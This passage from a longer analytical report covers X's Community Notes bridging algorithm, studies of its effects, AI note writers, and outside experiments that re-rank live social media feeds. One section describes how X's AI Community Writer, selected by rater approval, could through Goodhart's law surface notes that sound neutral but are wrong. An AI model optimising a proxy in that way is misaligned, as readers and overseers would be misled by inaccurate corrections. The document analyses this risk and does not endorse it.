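| Viewpoint factor, fₙ | −0.52 | 0 |
| Helpfulness, iₙ | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| Result under the bridging rule | Not shown | Shown |

For Note A, the formula predicts 0.2 + 0.25 + 0.52 = 0.97 for the first camp and 0.2 + 0.25 − 0.52 = −0.07 for the second, almost exactly how they voted. The viewpoint term accounts for most of the praise, so the formula attributes little of it to the note's own helpfulness. Note B's ratings don't depend on viewpoint, so the formula has to attribute them to the note's own helpfulness.

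The uneven penalty matters most when only one side rates a note. If the only ratings are 20 Helpful votes from the first camp, they can't show whether the note is good or merely partisan. With equal penalties of 0.15, the two terms would account for equal parts of the ratings, and iₙ would be 0.37, just short of the threshold. With the actual penalties, the viewpoint term accounts for five times as much as the helpfulness term, and iₙ is only 0.13.

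The 2022 version also ran the calculation twice. After the first run, it dropped raters whose early ratings had matched the provisional verdicts less than 66% of the time. This rule and a similar one for people who had written poor notes removed about half of all raters and ratings. The filtering makes sabotage harder, but it can also exclude honest people who often disagree with the consensus.

### How contributors responded

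New rules can change how people behave, as Facebook's 2018 formula did for publishers and political parties. In *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026) compared 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors from the months before and after the switch to bridging. Contributors' ratings of one another split less neatly into two opposing camps after the switch, with the score on a measure of this division falling from 0.74 to 0.65. But the share of negative interactions rose from 32% to 39%.

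Bertani and colleagues suggest that raters may have been looking for an easy way to earn writing privileges. A rater can reject a note after finding one obvious flaw, while approving it properly means checking its sources. The study can't show that the algorithm caused either change, because the program was growing at the same time. However, the pattern was similar among people who contributed in both periods.

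Ten independent evaluators also judged 160 notes, half from each period. The later notes scored higher on average (28.8 against 15.5), but the difference could easily be due to chance in a sample this small (p = 0.155).

### Where a note acts

The bridging algorithm only chooses which notes to show, and X still ranks posts by predicted engagement. In the invented collection of 10,000 posts, the 100 provocative posts would still start at the top of the feed, and nothing would change until a note appeared under one of them.

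If readers who see a note are less willing to like or repost the post, the post gets less engagement and the feed shows it to fewer people. The other remedies change how the platform uses people's clicks and comments, while notes are meant to make those clicks and comments better informed. Notes do not address accurate posts that people read in anger and later regret reading.

### Effects on belief and sharing

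Wojcik and colleagues, who worked at Twitter, tested the notes on Twitter users outside the program. They showed a random group a misleading tweet alone and another group the same tweet with a note, then asked both groups whether they agreed with the tweet's main claim. In December 2021, notes chosen by the bridging method reduced agreement by 41%, compared with 22% for notes that passed the 84% rule. In an April 2022 survey of almost 16,000 people, notes chosen by the bridging method reduced agreement by 26%.

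The later figure is safer to rely on. Twitter used the December survey to choose among several algorithms, and an algorithm chosen this way usually looks better in the survey than it is, which is a small-scale example of regressional Goodhart. But the April survey also included notes that scored too low for X to display, so it may understate the effect of the notes people see.

The notes changed Democrats' and Republicans' beliefs by about the same amount, but nearly 80% of Democrats called the selected notes helpful, compared with close to half of Republicans. Agreement among the volunteers who rate notes is therefore an imperfect guide to agreement among the public.

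Twitter also ran a live experiment in which it randomly chose which users could see notes. People who saw a note on a post were 25% to 34% less likely to like or retweet it. Such an experiment measures individual decisions well but not the full effect on a post's spread, because each person who declines to share a post also keeps it from others.

Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, estimated that wider effect. From March to June 2023 they tracked 40,078 posts with proposed notes, checking the numbers every five minutes. X displayed notes on 6,757 of them. For each of these posts, the researchers built a synthetic control, a weighted average of posts without displayed notes that had followed nearly the same path until the note appeared. They then compared each post with its control over the next 48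 hours.

| Measure | Change in growth after the note | Change over the post's whole life |
|---|---|---|
| Reposts | −46.1% | −11.6% |
| Likes | −44.1% | −13.3% |
| Replies | −21.9% | −6.9% |
| Views | −13.5% | −5.5% |

These results fit Twitter's own experiment. If views fell by 13.5% and reposts by 46.1%, reposts per view fell by about 38%, and likes per view by about 35%. Twitter reported a slightly lower range, and its researchers thought technical problems had made them underestimate the effect.

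Replies fell only half as much as likes, perhaps because people were arguing about the note or the correction. In the formula Twitter published that year, a reply counted for far more than a like. A feed using that formula would have lowered the post's ranking less than the fall in likes and reposts suggests, which may partly explain why views fell so little.

Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2024), in *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media*, used a different method, difference-in-differences, on posts from October 2022 to June 2024. They matched each post that had a displayed note with a similar post that didn't, and compared how the two groups' repost rates changed when the note appeared. The method assumes that these rates would have followed parallel trends without the note, as they did in the hours before it appeared. The final version, *Community-based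 fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)*, draws on 237,180 posts and estimates that notes reduced later reposts by 61.2%.

That is more than Slaughter and colleagues found, but the two studies measured different periods. Chuai and colleagues report in their preprint that the effect grew over the program's first two years, from about 25% in the first month to 70% in the twenty-first, and Slaughter and colleagues collected their data fairly early. Chuai and colleagues' main estimate also leaves out the first hour after a note appears, when the effect was weakest, and stops at 12 hours.

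The preprint also reports that a displayed note roughly doubled the odds that an author would delete the post. Authors deleted 17.3% of posts with displayed notes, compared with 9.8% of the others. Some might have deleted their posts anyway, since posts whose notes win broad agreement probably contain clearer errors.

### Why the roll-out had little overall effect

*Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?*, an earlier study by an overlapping team, compared engagement with misleading tweets before and after Twitter introduced the program. It found no evidence of a significant drop in retweets or likes. A note can halve later sharing even if the program has no detectable overall effect, because most notes never appear and most of those that do arrive late.

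In the preprint by Chuai and colleagues, the median displayed note appeared 18.1 hours after the post. Posts with displayed notes received half of the reposts from their first 36 hours within 6.25 hours. The delay was slightly shorter by early 2025, when Bouchaud and Ramaciotti measured a median of 15 hours and 17 minutes. About five hours of that came after someone submitted the note, so much of the delay is the wait for someone to write one.

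Slaughter and colleagues' averages show how much the delay limits a note's effect. Without a note, the average noted post would have reached 2,234 reposts. The note prevented 259 of them, which was 46.1% of the reposts still to come when it appeared. That means only about 560 reposts, a quarter of the total, were still to come, so even a note that stopped all further sharing could have prevented no more than that.

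The overall effect is smaller still, because only 16.9% of the posts with a proposed note in the same data ever displayed one. If all posts were equally popular, the program would have cut total reposts of these posts by 16.9% of 11.6%, or about 2%. Chuai and colleagues found that posts with displayed notes tended to be more popular, which might raise the figure to 3%. The figure would be lower if it included misleading posts on which nobody proposed a note. A study that compares engagement before and after a launch could easily miss a change this small.

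Individual notes can still be useful despite the small total. Someone who sees the post on its second day also sees the correction, and the average note prevented 159,592 views, which is a lot for a few sentences by a volunteer. But a feed selects its top posts in the first hours, mostly without help from notes.

### Elections and other divisive subjects

X withholds a note when the two sides can't agree on it, even if the note is true. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 12% of notes on allegedly misleading posts reached Helpful status, under 3% were rejected, and 85% remained undecided. They then compared notes about four elections with all notes written in the same country and period.

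| Election | Election notes shown | All notes shown |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

By comparison, 39% of notes about scams, fraud and impersonation were shown. Prominent political accounts also had low rates. Among posts with proposed notes, about 3% of those by Elon Musk, X's owner, and fewer than 0.1% of those by Kamala Harris's campaign had a note shown.

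Bouchaud and Ramaciotti conclude that the method "systematically" under-moderates polarizing content because of its design. The comparison alone doesn't quite prove this, because election notes might contain more opinion and weaker evidence than other notes, in which case X would be right to show fewer of them. The researchers didn't check the accuracy of the notes that failed.

Evidence from the 2026 midterms makes that explanation less convincing, because the posts examined were false. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, reviewed 189 posts on X that repeated election claims it had already debunked. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims* (2026) reports that only 13 of them (6.9%) carried a note. Musk had advanced four of the false claims, and none of those posts had a note. X did not respond to a request for comment from the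 news agency AFP, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says*.

NewsGuard's count doesn't show how many of the 189 posts had accurate notes waiting for approval. DiResta (2026), in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, describes a rumor that spread in June 2026 that Spencer Pratt, a candidate for mayor, had received none of 24,000 newly counted votes. Contributors proposed about fifty notes to correct it, but none appeared because raters couldn't agree on facts that anyone could check.

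Wojcik and colleagues at Twitter anticipated this problem in 2022. They wrote that a bridging algorithm needs at least a few people on each side to agree, and that in an extreme case it might work well only on trivial topics. But they said that in practice Birdwatch was producing high-quality notes on contentious political and health topics. Later figures partly support them. Election notes do appear, though less often than others, and Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found displayed notes on posts from across the political spectrum in all 13 countries.

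X also has a reason to accept some missed corrections. If it lowered the threshold to 0.24, it would show both notes in the earlier example, including the one that a single camp had pushed through. Readers who saw many such notes might stop trusting the rest. COVID-19 vaccines are the one subject where outsiders have checked many displayed notes closely, and a 2024 study in the medical journal JAMA rated 97% of those notes entirely accurate. A strict threshold probably helps keep accuracy high, but it leaves many false posts without a note.

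The need for cross-party agreement limits Community Notes as a remedy for engagement metrics, because notes most often fail to win that agreement on politically divisive posts, which are among those that draw the most replies and angry reshares. Notes do reach some very popular posts, since the noted posts that Slaughter and colleagues studied averaged 2.7 million views. But readers agree most easily about a scam or a doctored video, where people of any party have the same interest in knowing the truth.

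### The supply of volunteers

Notes depend on unpaid work by a fairly small group. Indicator, a publication about online deception, reports that between 30,000 and 40,000 people a month wrote at least one note during 2024, and that the number mostly declined in 2025. The top 1% of authors wrote almost a third of the notes X displayed in 2024.

*Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) finds that a small minority of users supplies a disproportionate share of ratings and is substantially more polarized than other users. The algorithm can correct for these raters' viewpoints, but it can't supply the judgments of moderate people who don't take part. When most active raters on both sides are strong partisans, fewer notes will satisfy both sides.

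Organized groups can also hide a note. Columbia Journalism Review describes a note that reached Helpful status about three hours after someone proposed it. The post's author then asked more than 160,000 followers on the messaging app Telegram to rate the note as not helpful, and within about a day it had disappeared. The magazine's researchers found at least twenty more such appeals from this channel and one other. Bridging gives some protection against a one-sided campaign, since the viewpoint term should absorb the votes, but a note that starts just above 0.40 can lose Helpful status after a small drop in its score.

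### AI note writers

Since September 2025, X has let people run AI programs that propose notes. Human contributors still rate the notes, under the same algorithm. Purnell (2026) examines the first seven months in *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study for R Street, a think tank that favors limited regulation. R Street counted 27 enrolled AI accounts. Purnell also argues that the most useful thing policymakers can do is preserve the conditions that produced Community Notes, including federal restraint and Section 230, the law that shields platforms from liability for what users post. This political position does not affect the count, which others can check in X's public data.

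The AI accounts took over much of the writing within months. Soon after the launch, eight of them were producing 5% to 10% of the notes displayed each day, according to Columbia Journalism Review. Indicator found that eight accounts wrote 50.3% of displayed notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. It described the people behind them as a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers, but the most prolific AI writer belongs to X itself. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on the program, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that X's Community Writer produced 52% of displayed notes in June 2026.

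The Community Writer first predicts which posts are likely to end up with a displayed note, using their text, engagement and author's history. Two versions of X's language model Grok research the post and draft notes, and other models reject drafts that raters would probably dislike or that the cited sources don't support. If a note's early ratings are poor, the program deletes it, sometimes after only three ratings, which saves volunteers' time. The Community Writer's notes received 22% of all ratings and made up more than half of the displayed notes.

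By September 2026, X was displaying 86% more notes a day than just before it allowed AI writers. Some of that growth may have other causes, but 42% of the posts with a displayed note in June had only AI-written notes. Miller and colleagues take this as a sign that human contributors were satisfied with the AI's notes. It could also mean that people stop writing notes once an AI regularly writes them first.

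AI writers could shorten the delay, since the Community Writer submitted the first surviving note on 60% of the posts where it competed with another writer. But the median post was already about three hours old when it entered the largest list that X gives to AI writers, and a note then needed around ten ratings. A typical post gets half of its shares in about the first six hours.

Writing notes faster can't solve a lack of agreement among raters. In *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (October 2026), DiResta described running an AI writer that corrected election rumors. One rumor claimed that the politician James Talarico had been in a mental institution. People and programs proposed more than a hundred notes on the most popular posts about it, and about 2% had reached Helpful status when DiResta checked. DiResta's own note had received five ratings.

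X's rules for AI writers also steer them away from such subjects. The number of notes that a program may submit depends on its hit rate:

hit rate = (helpful − not helpful) / (helpful + not helpful + undecided)

A program's hit rate is its helpful notes minus its unhelpful ones, as a share of all its notes. A program with 15 helpful notes, 5 unhelpful ones and 80 undecided has a hit rate of 10%, which allows it 50 notes a day. At 20%, the limit is 500. X leaves out undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings, so notes on obscure posts don't lower the rate. But a program that specializes in elections will get many ratings and little agreement, which does lower it. DiResta's program began writing about health to improve its numbers. Its notes on subjects such as the causes of body odor did well, but raters were hostile to notes saying that COVID vaccines are safe.

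This is an example of Goodhart's law. Agreement between opposing camps is a proxy for a note's accuracy and usefulness, and it has worked well while volunteers have written notes for their own reasons. The Community Writer, however, drafts several candidates and submits those that its models predict both sides will approve. If raters sometimes approve a note because it sounds neutral and cites a respectable source, selecting strongly for approval will turn up notes that have those qualities but are wrong. X's program has a separate check on its sources when a post includes pictures or video, and people still make the final decision. But Miller and colleagues judge the Community Writer mainly by how often raters approve its notes, which can't reveal this kind of error.

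Since February 2026, Grok has also drafted some notes on X, which contributors then improve with ratings and written suggestions (*How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, 2026). People who know about a breaking event can add facts that a language model couldn't find. DiResta saw the inability to find such facts as one of the main weaknesses of AI writers.

### From notes to posts, and to other platforms

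In July 2025 X started a small trial that looked for agreement on posts, as well as notes, among people who usually disagree. Some Community Notes contributors saw a message on posts that were getting likes from such people, and could give their opinion of the posts. The trial didn't replace X's engagement formula, but a signal like this could change which posts reach the top of a feed, as outside researchers have tried to do in experiments on live feeds.

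Other companies have copied Community Notes. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would replace fact-checking on Facebook, Instagram and Threads in the United States with a program based on X's, using the same open-source algorithm (de la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld, 2025, *The trust-consensus paradox*). TikTok and YouTube have similar programs. In September 2026 Meta began testing notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America, as a step toward replacing its fact-checkers there. The Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its decisions, has said that notes are not an adequate replacement.

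In the United States, Meta also stopped demoting hoaxes, whose reach its classifiers could cut by more than 90%. On X, displaying a note reduced a post's total views by 5.5%. These figures aren't strictly comparable because they come from different platforms and kinds of post, but demotion acts directly on the ranking and can begin before anyone has written a correction.

Notes also draw on the work of professional fact-checkers. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that in the United States, notes citing a fact-checking article reached Helpful status 21.3% of the time, well above the average. If platforms stop paying for fact-checks, volunteers will have fewer of them to cite. *Community Notes* (2025), a study of the program in different languages, adds that bridging can't make up for a lack of volunteers. A false post in a language with few contributors may never get a note for others to rate.

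Almost everything known about Community Notes comes from the notes and ratings that X publishes. Meta and TikTok copied the program without that openness, as Indicator points out, so outsiders will find it hard to tell how well their versions work.

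## Outside experiments that re-ranked live feeds

Some researchers have tested remedies without a platform's help, by changing the feeds of volunteers themselves.

### How to change a feed from outside

Outside researchers usually re-rank feeds with an extension that participants add to Chrome or a similar browser. When a participant opens X, the extension intercepts the posts X has sent before the browser displays them. It forwards their text to the researchers' server, where a language model or another classifier scores each post. The server returns the posts in a new order, and the participant sees what looks like an ordinary feed.

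This method works only in desktop browsers, and the extension receives only posts that the platform has already picked, often about 50 at a time. In the invented collection of 10,000 posts, the top 50 by engagement are all provocative, so reordering them would achieve nothing. Real feeds are more mixed, but the platform's selection still limits what reordering can do, so some researchers also add posts from elsewhere.

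Researchers can also experiment with feeds without using extensions. Bluesky, a social network similar to X, has an open design that lets outsiders build whole feeds from its public posts. Another option is to use a platform's own settings. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned American users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one increased engagement and made users' political opinions more conservative. But this approach can compare only the feeds that X already offers.

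### What Twitter users said they wanted to see

Smitha Milli, who led the 2021 study of value on Twitter, later tested the platform's ranking against users' stated preferences (what they say they want rather than what they click on). For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. For each person, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

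In the preprint of the study, Milli and colleagues report how the engagement ranking differed from the chronological list, in standard deviations:

| Measure | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The tweets in the engagement ranking were also more partisan and more hostile to political opponents, by 0.24 standard deviations each. Readers felt worse about the other party after reading them.

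The gain in the last row is tiny. If ratings followed a normal distribution, a random tweet from the engagement list would be rated higher than a random tweet from the chronological list about 52% of the time. For political tweets, the figure would be only about 45%. These are some of the best public data on the top of a real ranking, because participants rated the tweets that Twitter had put first. But the chronological list is a fairly demanding comparison, since people had chosen to follow every account in it.

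Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed based on stated preferences. They gave each tweet 1 point if the person wanted to see more like it, 0 if the person was indifferent and −1 if not, and kept the ten highest-scoring of about 20 tweets. This list contained less anger, sadness, anxiety and partisan hostility than the engagement ranking, and more happiness.

However, almost all of the drop in hostility came from showing fewer tweets from the other party and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. A Democrat's list would have fewer Republican insults about Democrats but about as many Democratic insults about Republicans. A feed that gives people what they ask for may therefore show them more posts they already agree with. The new list also made no significant difference to how people felt about either party.

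A small change in tie-breaking seemed to help. Many tweets tied because there were only three possible ratings, and the researchers had been breaking ties at random. When they ranked the less hostile of the tied tweets first, hostility fell sharply and the list no longer favored the reader's own side.

Nobody used the simulated feed. It also relied on each person's own answers, whereas a platform would have to use weak predictions for nearly all of those answers. Twitter's engagement ranking had chosen about half of the 20 tweets. Milli and colleagues suggest that people might welcome polite tweets from the other party if a larger pool contained more of them.

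Stated preferences also depend on what researchers ask. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compares recommendations based on what people actually wanted with ones based on what they ideally wanted. People were less likely to choose the recommendations based on their ideal preferences and enjoyed them less, but they felt their time was better spent and were more willing to use the service again. Someone asked "Do you want to see tweets like this?" could answer with either their actual or their ideal preference.

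### Posts that clash with users' values

People can also state preferences about broad values instead of single posts. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, studied 715 American users of X in September and October 2024. They measured how much each person cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and humility, and used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts. They then examined which posts X promoted from followed accounts into the main "For You" feed.

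For each person, the researchers calculated a rank correlation between the values the person held and the values in the posts. It is 1 if both lists have the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Posts from followed accounts matched people's values fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.30, but the correlation with the values X promoted was −0.15. X tended to promote posts about obeying rules, security and tradition, and to demote posts about caring, dependability and protecting nature.

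The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04). A replication found a similar figure for Democrats (−0.20) but a slightly positive one for Republicans (0.04), so the evidence for a mismatch is much stronger for Democrats.

Epstein and colleagues think replies may explain the pattern. The posts that people liked and reposted tended to match their values, with correlations from 0.22 to 0.41. For replies, the correlations were −0.07 among Democrats and 0.06 among Republicans. If people reply to posts that offend them, a ranking that gives replies a large weight will keep showing them more such posts.

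The evidence for this explanation is thin. The researchers had only 961 labeled actions, from 149 people. Replies made up 6.8% of the recorded actions, and if the same share applies to the labeled ones, the analysis includes about 65 replies. Epstein and colleagues say the mechanism still needs a causal test.

A clash of values also doesn't prove that a post was worthless to the reader. Someone who cares little about tradition might be glad to read about the restoration of a medieval church. Milli and colleagues' question about each tweet comes closer to measuring its value to the user.

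Still, X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, also blamed predicted replies. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) quotes him as calling them the largest source of "ragebait", posts designed to make people angry. He said X had since multiplied the reply prediction by 15 for posts from friends, and this had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. He didn't explain how X measured the drop. Like Facebook's closeness multipliers, the change would still reward an argument between friends.

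The researchers have also built an extension that re-ranks a feed by the values a person chooses. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) reports that the resulting order was uncorrelated with that of the engagement feed. X had already filtered the posts by predicted engagement, which can hide a correlation, so the result doesn't quite show that engagement and values are unrelated across all posts. Epstein told 404 Media that such feeds could create "value echo chambers", a problem similar to the one in the simulated Twitter feed.

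### Bridging for whole feeds

Aviv Ovadya and Luke Thorburn proposed bridging as a way to counter destructive division in all kinds of rankings, including those of posts and comments. A post that wins approval from both sides of a divide was probably written with both in mind. Facebook tested the idea on comments in 2020, using approval from politically diverse users as a signal for ranking comments higher.

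In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, the largest outside test of the idea, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) invited researchers to submit ranking algorithms that might improve relations between political opponents. They chose three winners with the help of expert judges, added two algorithms of their own, and tested all five on Facebook, X and Reddit at once from September 2024 to February 2025. The final sample had 9,386 people, including 2,729 in a control group with ordinary feeds. To rule out a slower feed as an explanation for the results, they sent the control group's posts through the same server with the same delay.

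The two algorithms that the team added, Uprank Bridging and Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic, only reorder posts and comments. They use classifiers from Jigsaw, a unit of Google that paid for part of this work. Uprank Bridging sorts by the average of six scores, for reasoning, personal stories, shared interests, compassion, respect and curiosity. The other algorithm also subtracts penalties:

score = B − ½P − ½T

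Here *B* is the average of the same six scores, *P* is a weighted average for manipulative rhetoric such as fearmongering and stereotyping, and *T* is an average for toxicity such as insults and threats. Suppose a calm post about a school budget has B = 0.5, P = 0.1 and T = 0.1. A moving personal story that ends in a rant about the other party has B = 0.6, P = 0.7 and T = 0.3. Uprank Bridging ranks the story first, by 0.6 to 0.5. With the penalties, the calm post ranks first, by 0.40 to 0.10.

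The three winning algorithms bring in new posts:

| Algorithm | What it does |
|---|---|
| Diverse Approval | Replaces political posts with ones that a language model expects both Republicans and Democrats to find valuable, interesting and engaging |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaces the most political fifth of the feed with posts that contradict political stereotypes, such as a conservative praising a Democrat |
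| Add News | Adds posts from 95 reliable news outlets across the political spectrum, matched to topics in the person's feed, up to 15% of the total |

Diverse Approval, which Thorburn helped build, comes closest to the original proposal. The model predicts how much an average member of each party would approve of a post, on a scale from 1 to 5, and the lower rating becomes the post's score. The team did not systematically check these predictions.

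### What each algorithm changed

The main outcome was affective polarization, which is how much more warmly people feel toward their own party than the other. An index of it fell by 0.027 standard deviations across all five algorithms. This effect is so small that a random person with a changed feed would be less polarized than a random person in the control group about 50.8% of the time.

The index includes a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate each party from 0 to 100. The average gap between the two ratings was about 40 points, and the new feeds reduced it by about 1.5. Stray and colleagues compare this with a long-term rise of about 0.6 points a year in the United States, so the reduction equals about two and a half years of that rise. On its own, however, the thermometer result just misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

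The researchers also measured experience on the platforms, using an index of four questions about whether, in the past two weeks, people had made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, been affected negatively by something, or seen content that was bad for the world. The table gives polarization and experience results in standard deviations and time results in minutes per day. A dagger marks results significant at the 5% level.

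| Algorithm | Polarization | Experience | Facebook time | X time | Reddit time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042† | −0.016 | −0.37† | +0.48† | −0.22† |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51† | +0.01 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064† | −0.46† | +0.36† | −0.14 |
| Add News | −0.044† | −0.068† | −0.38† | +0.19 | −0.04 |
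| Reported overall result | −0.027† | −0.038† | −0.37† | +0.32† | −0.20† |

Add News and the version of Uprank Bridging with penalties account for most of the fall in polarization. The other algorithms moved it in the same direction, but the experiment was too small to show which of the five was best. Add News and Challenging Stereotypes account for most of the fall in experience. Diverse Approval, the algorithm closest to the original idea of bridging, had the smallest effect on both.

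The overall figures for time probably cover only the two algorithms that use Jigsaw's classifiers. They match a separate result for that pair almost to the third decimal place, and they don't fit the five individual results. A simple average of the five gives about +0.13 minutes a day on X, −0.29 on Facebook and −0.12 on Reddit. These changes are in the same directions as the overall figures, but the gain on X is less than half as large.

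The gain on X also came from people who already used it regularly. When the researchers left out everyone who had spent more than five minutes a week on X before the experiment, time on X did not rise, and total time on the three platforms fell by 0.43 minutes a day. Some regular users may have moved from Facebook or Reddit to X, since the experiment changed all three at once. The researchers say they don't know why X differed from the others.

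Stray and colleagues conclude that a healthier ranking need not conflict with a platform's business. Most of their results for X support this. But people would have spent less time on Facebook under four of the five algorithms, though by less than half a minute a day.

### Experiments that targeted hostile posts

Other researchers have tried reducing hostility in feeds instead of adding agreement. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, ran a ten-day experiment with 1,256 users of X during the 2024 presidential campaign. A language model checked political posts for eight attitudes, including hatred of the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between parties. For one group, a browser extension moved posts expressing at least four of these attitudes far down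 the feed. In a separate experiment, it added such posts to feeds.

In the 2024 preprint, Piccardi and colleagues report that people who saw fewer of these posts for a week felt 2.1 degrees warmer toward the other party, on the same kind of thermometer, while people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. These results were only just statistically significant. About three-quarters of participants said they hadn't noticed any effect on their experience of X, so they were less likely to be giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

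Stray and colleagues treat the 2.1 degrees as comparable with their own 1.5, but the 2.1 is a change in warmth toward the other party, while the 1.5 is a change in the gap between people's warmth toward their own party and toward the other. Part of the change in that gap came from people feeling slightly cooler toward their own side.

The preprint reports no significant change in engagement. Piccardi and colleagues suggest that any real effect would be small, but it could be larger than they suggest. People in the group with fewer hostile posts liked 4.15% of the posts they saw, compared with 4.96% in the control group, and reshared 0.46%, compared with 0.74%. These drops of about 16% and 38% may be due to chance, but they would matter a great deal to a platform if they were real.

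An earlier experiment did reduce engagement, according to an account by one of the researchers in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center. In the summer of 2022, the researchers' extension hid toxic posts and comments from some of 742 users of Facebook, X and YouTube for six weeks. It hid anything that a classifier predicted at least two in ten people would find rude, disrespectful or unreasonable. Time on Facebook fell by about 9%, and an index of engagement across the three platforms fell by 0.054 standard deviations. People whose feeds were filtered spent some of the time they saved on other sites, such as Reddit. Their own posts also became less toxic, although the extension never hid those from them.

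The researchers then tested whether the lost engagement meant people were worse off. In a survey experiment with 4,120 people, those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments. The researchers also asked how much people would want to be paid to read similar posts in the future. Some toxic posts raised that price, which suggests people found them unpleasant despite being curious about them. Other toxic posts did not, so the researchers call the effect on welfare mixed.

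According to Northwestern University (2026), William Brady and colleagues tested complete feeds on Bluesky. They recruited 2,000 Democrats and Republicans who used the platform and followed them for eight weeks around the 2024 election. One group got an engagement ranking modeled on those of the big platforms, another got a chronological feed, and a third got a new "diversified extremity" ranking that gave less weight to politically extreme users.

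According to a summary of **Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election**, the paper on the experiment, the engagement feed contained up to 79% more moral outrage than the chronological one after the election. It also led people to think that the two parties disliked each other more. The new ranking reduced divisive material by only about 6% to 7% compared with the engagement feed, and it did not significantly reduce animosity. Because the researchers built the engagement feed themselves, it may differ from what a company with years of data would show.

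### Whether bridging restores user value

Bridging aims to make opponents less hostile to each other, not directly to increase user value. A person could become less hostile while finding the feed duller or more upsetting. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, none of the five algorithms improved reported experience, and two made it worse.

The evidence for that harm is statistically stronger than the evidence for the benefit. The fall in the experience index is more than three times its standard error, while the fall in polarization is a little over twice its standard error. Stray and colleagues specified ten main outcomes in advance, which makes it easier to get a result as marginal as the one for polarization by chance, though the similar finding by Piccardi and colleagues makes chance a less likely explanation.

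The experience index is an imperfect measure of user value. None of its four questions is about whether people's time was well spent, and one is about the world instead of the user. Stray and colleagues describe the result in their abstract as an increase in negative experiences, but the index would also fall if people learned less or made fewer meaningful connections. They don't report the four answers separately. The index fell more among Democrats (0.050 standard deviations) than among Republicans (0.015).

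People with the Challenging Stereotypes feed spent more time on X and took about 11% more actions, such as likes and shares, across the three platforms, but they also reported worse experiences. A company that judged the algorithm by engagement on X would have launched it despite those reports.

The version of Uprank Bridging with penalties has the strongest case. It reduced polarization, increased time on X and raised trust in other people, without significantly worsening users' experience. The margin of error for experience runs from a fall of about 0.05 standard deviations to a gain of about 0.02. The version without penalties had no significant effect on polarization, so demoting insults and outrage may matter more than promoting compassion, but the difference between the two versions could also be due to chance.

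Experiments that reduced hostility had somewhat better effects on how people felt. When Piccardi and colleagues moved hostile posts down, people reported about 5 points less anger and 4 points less sadness on a 100-point scale while using X. They didn't feel calmer or more excited, and the emotional effects were gone when the researchers asked again after the experiment. On Bluesky, the engagement feed reduced people's enjoyment of the platform after the election, while the new ranking preserved or improved it.

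Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) presents the Bluesky result as a reason to hope for a more enjoyable experience. But participants rated the posts in the new feed as slightly less enjoyable, even though they enjoyed the platform as a whole at least as much. A survey about individual posts would have missed the benefit. Northwestern University also reports that participants had a positive experience with the chronological feed, so the benefit may have come from removing the engagement ranking rather than from what replaced it.

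People don't necessarily recognize a bridging feed as better, either. *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs*, from the University of Copenhagen, describes an online experiment in which 1,000 Americans read short artificial feeds of three posts. Posts approved by both liberals and conservatives increased agreement in some cases. Posts approved by the reader's own side led to the most polarized and least accurate beliefs. Participants still rated those feeds as more insightful, so a platform that relied on a survey of these readers would have chosen the feed that left them less accurate.

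### What might change if a platform adopted bridging

Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a platform used their algorithms for everyone. The extension couldn't re-rank feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling. People who become less hostile tend to share less hostile posts, which would improve their friends' feeds. And politicians, journalists and other creators might change what they write to suit the new ranking.

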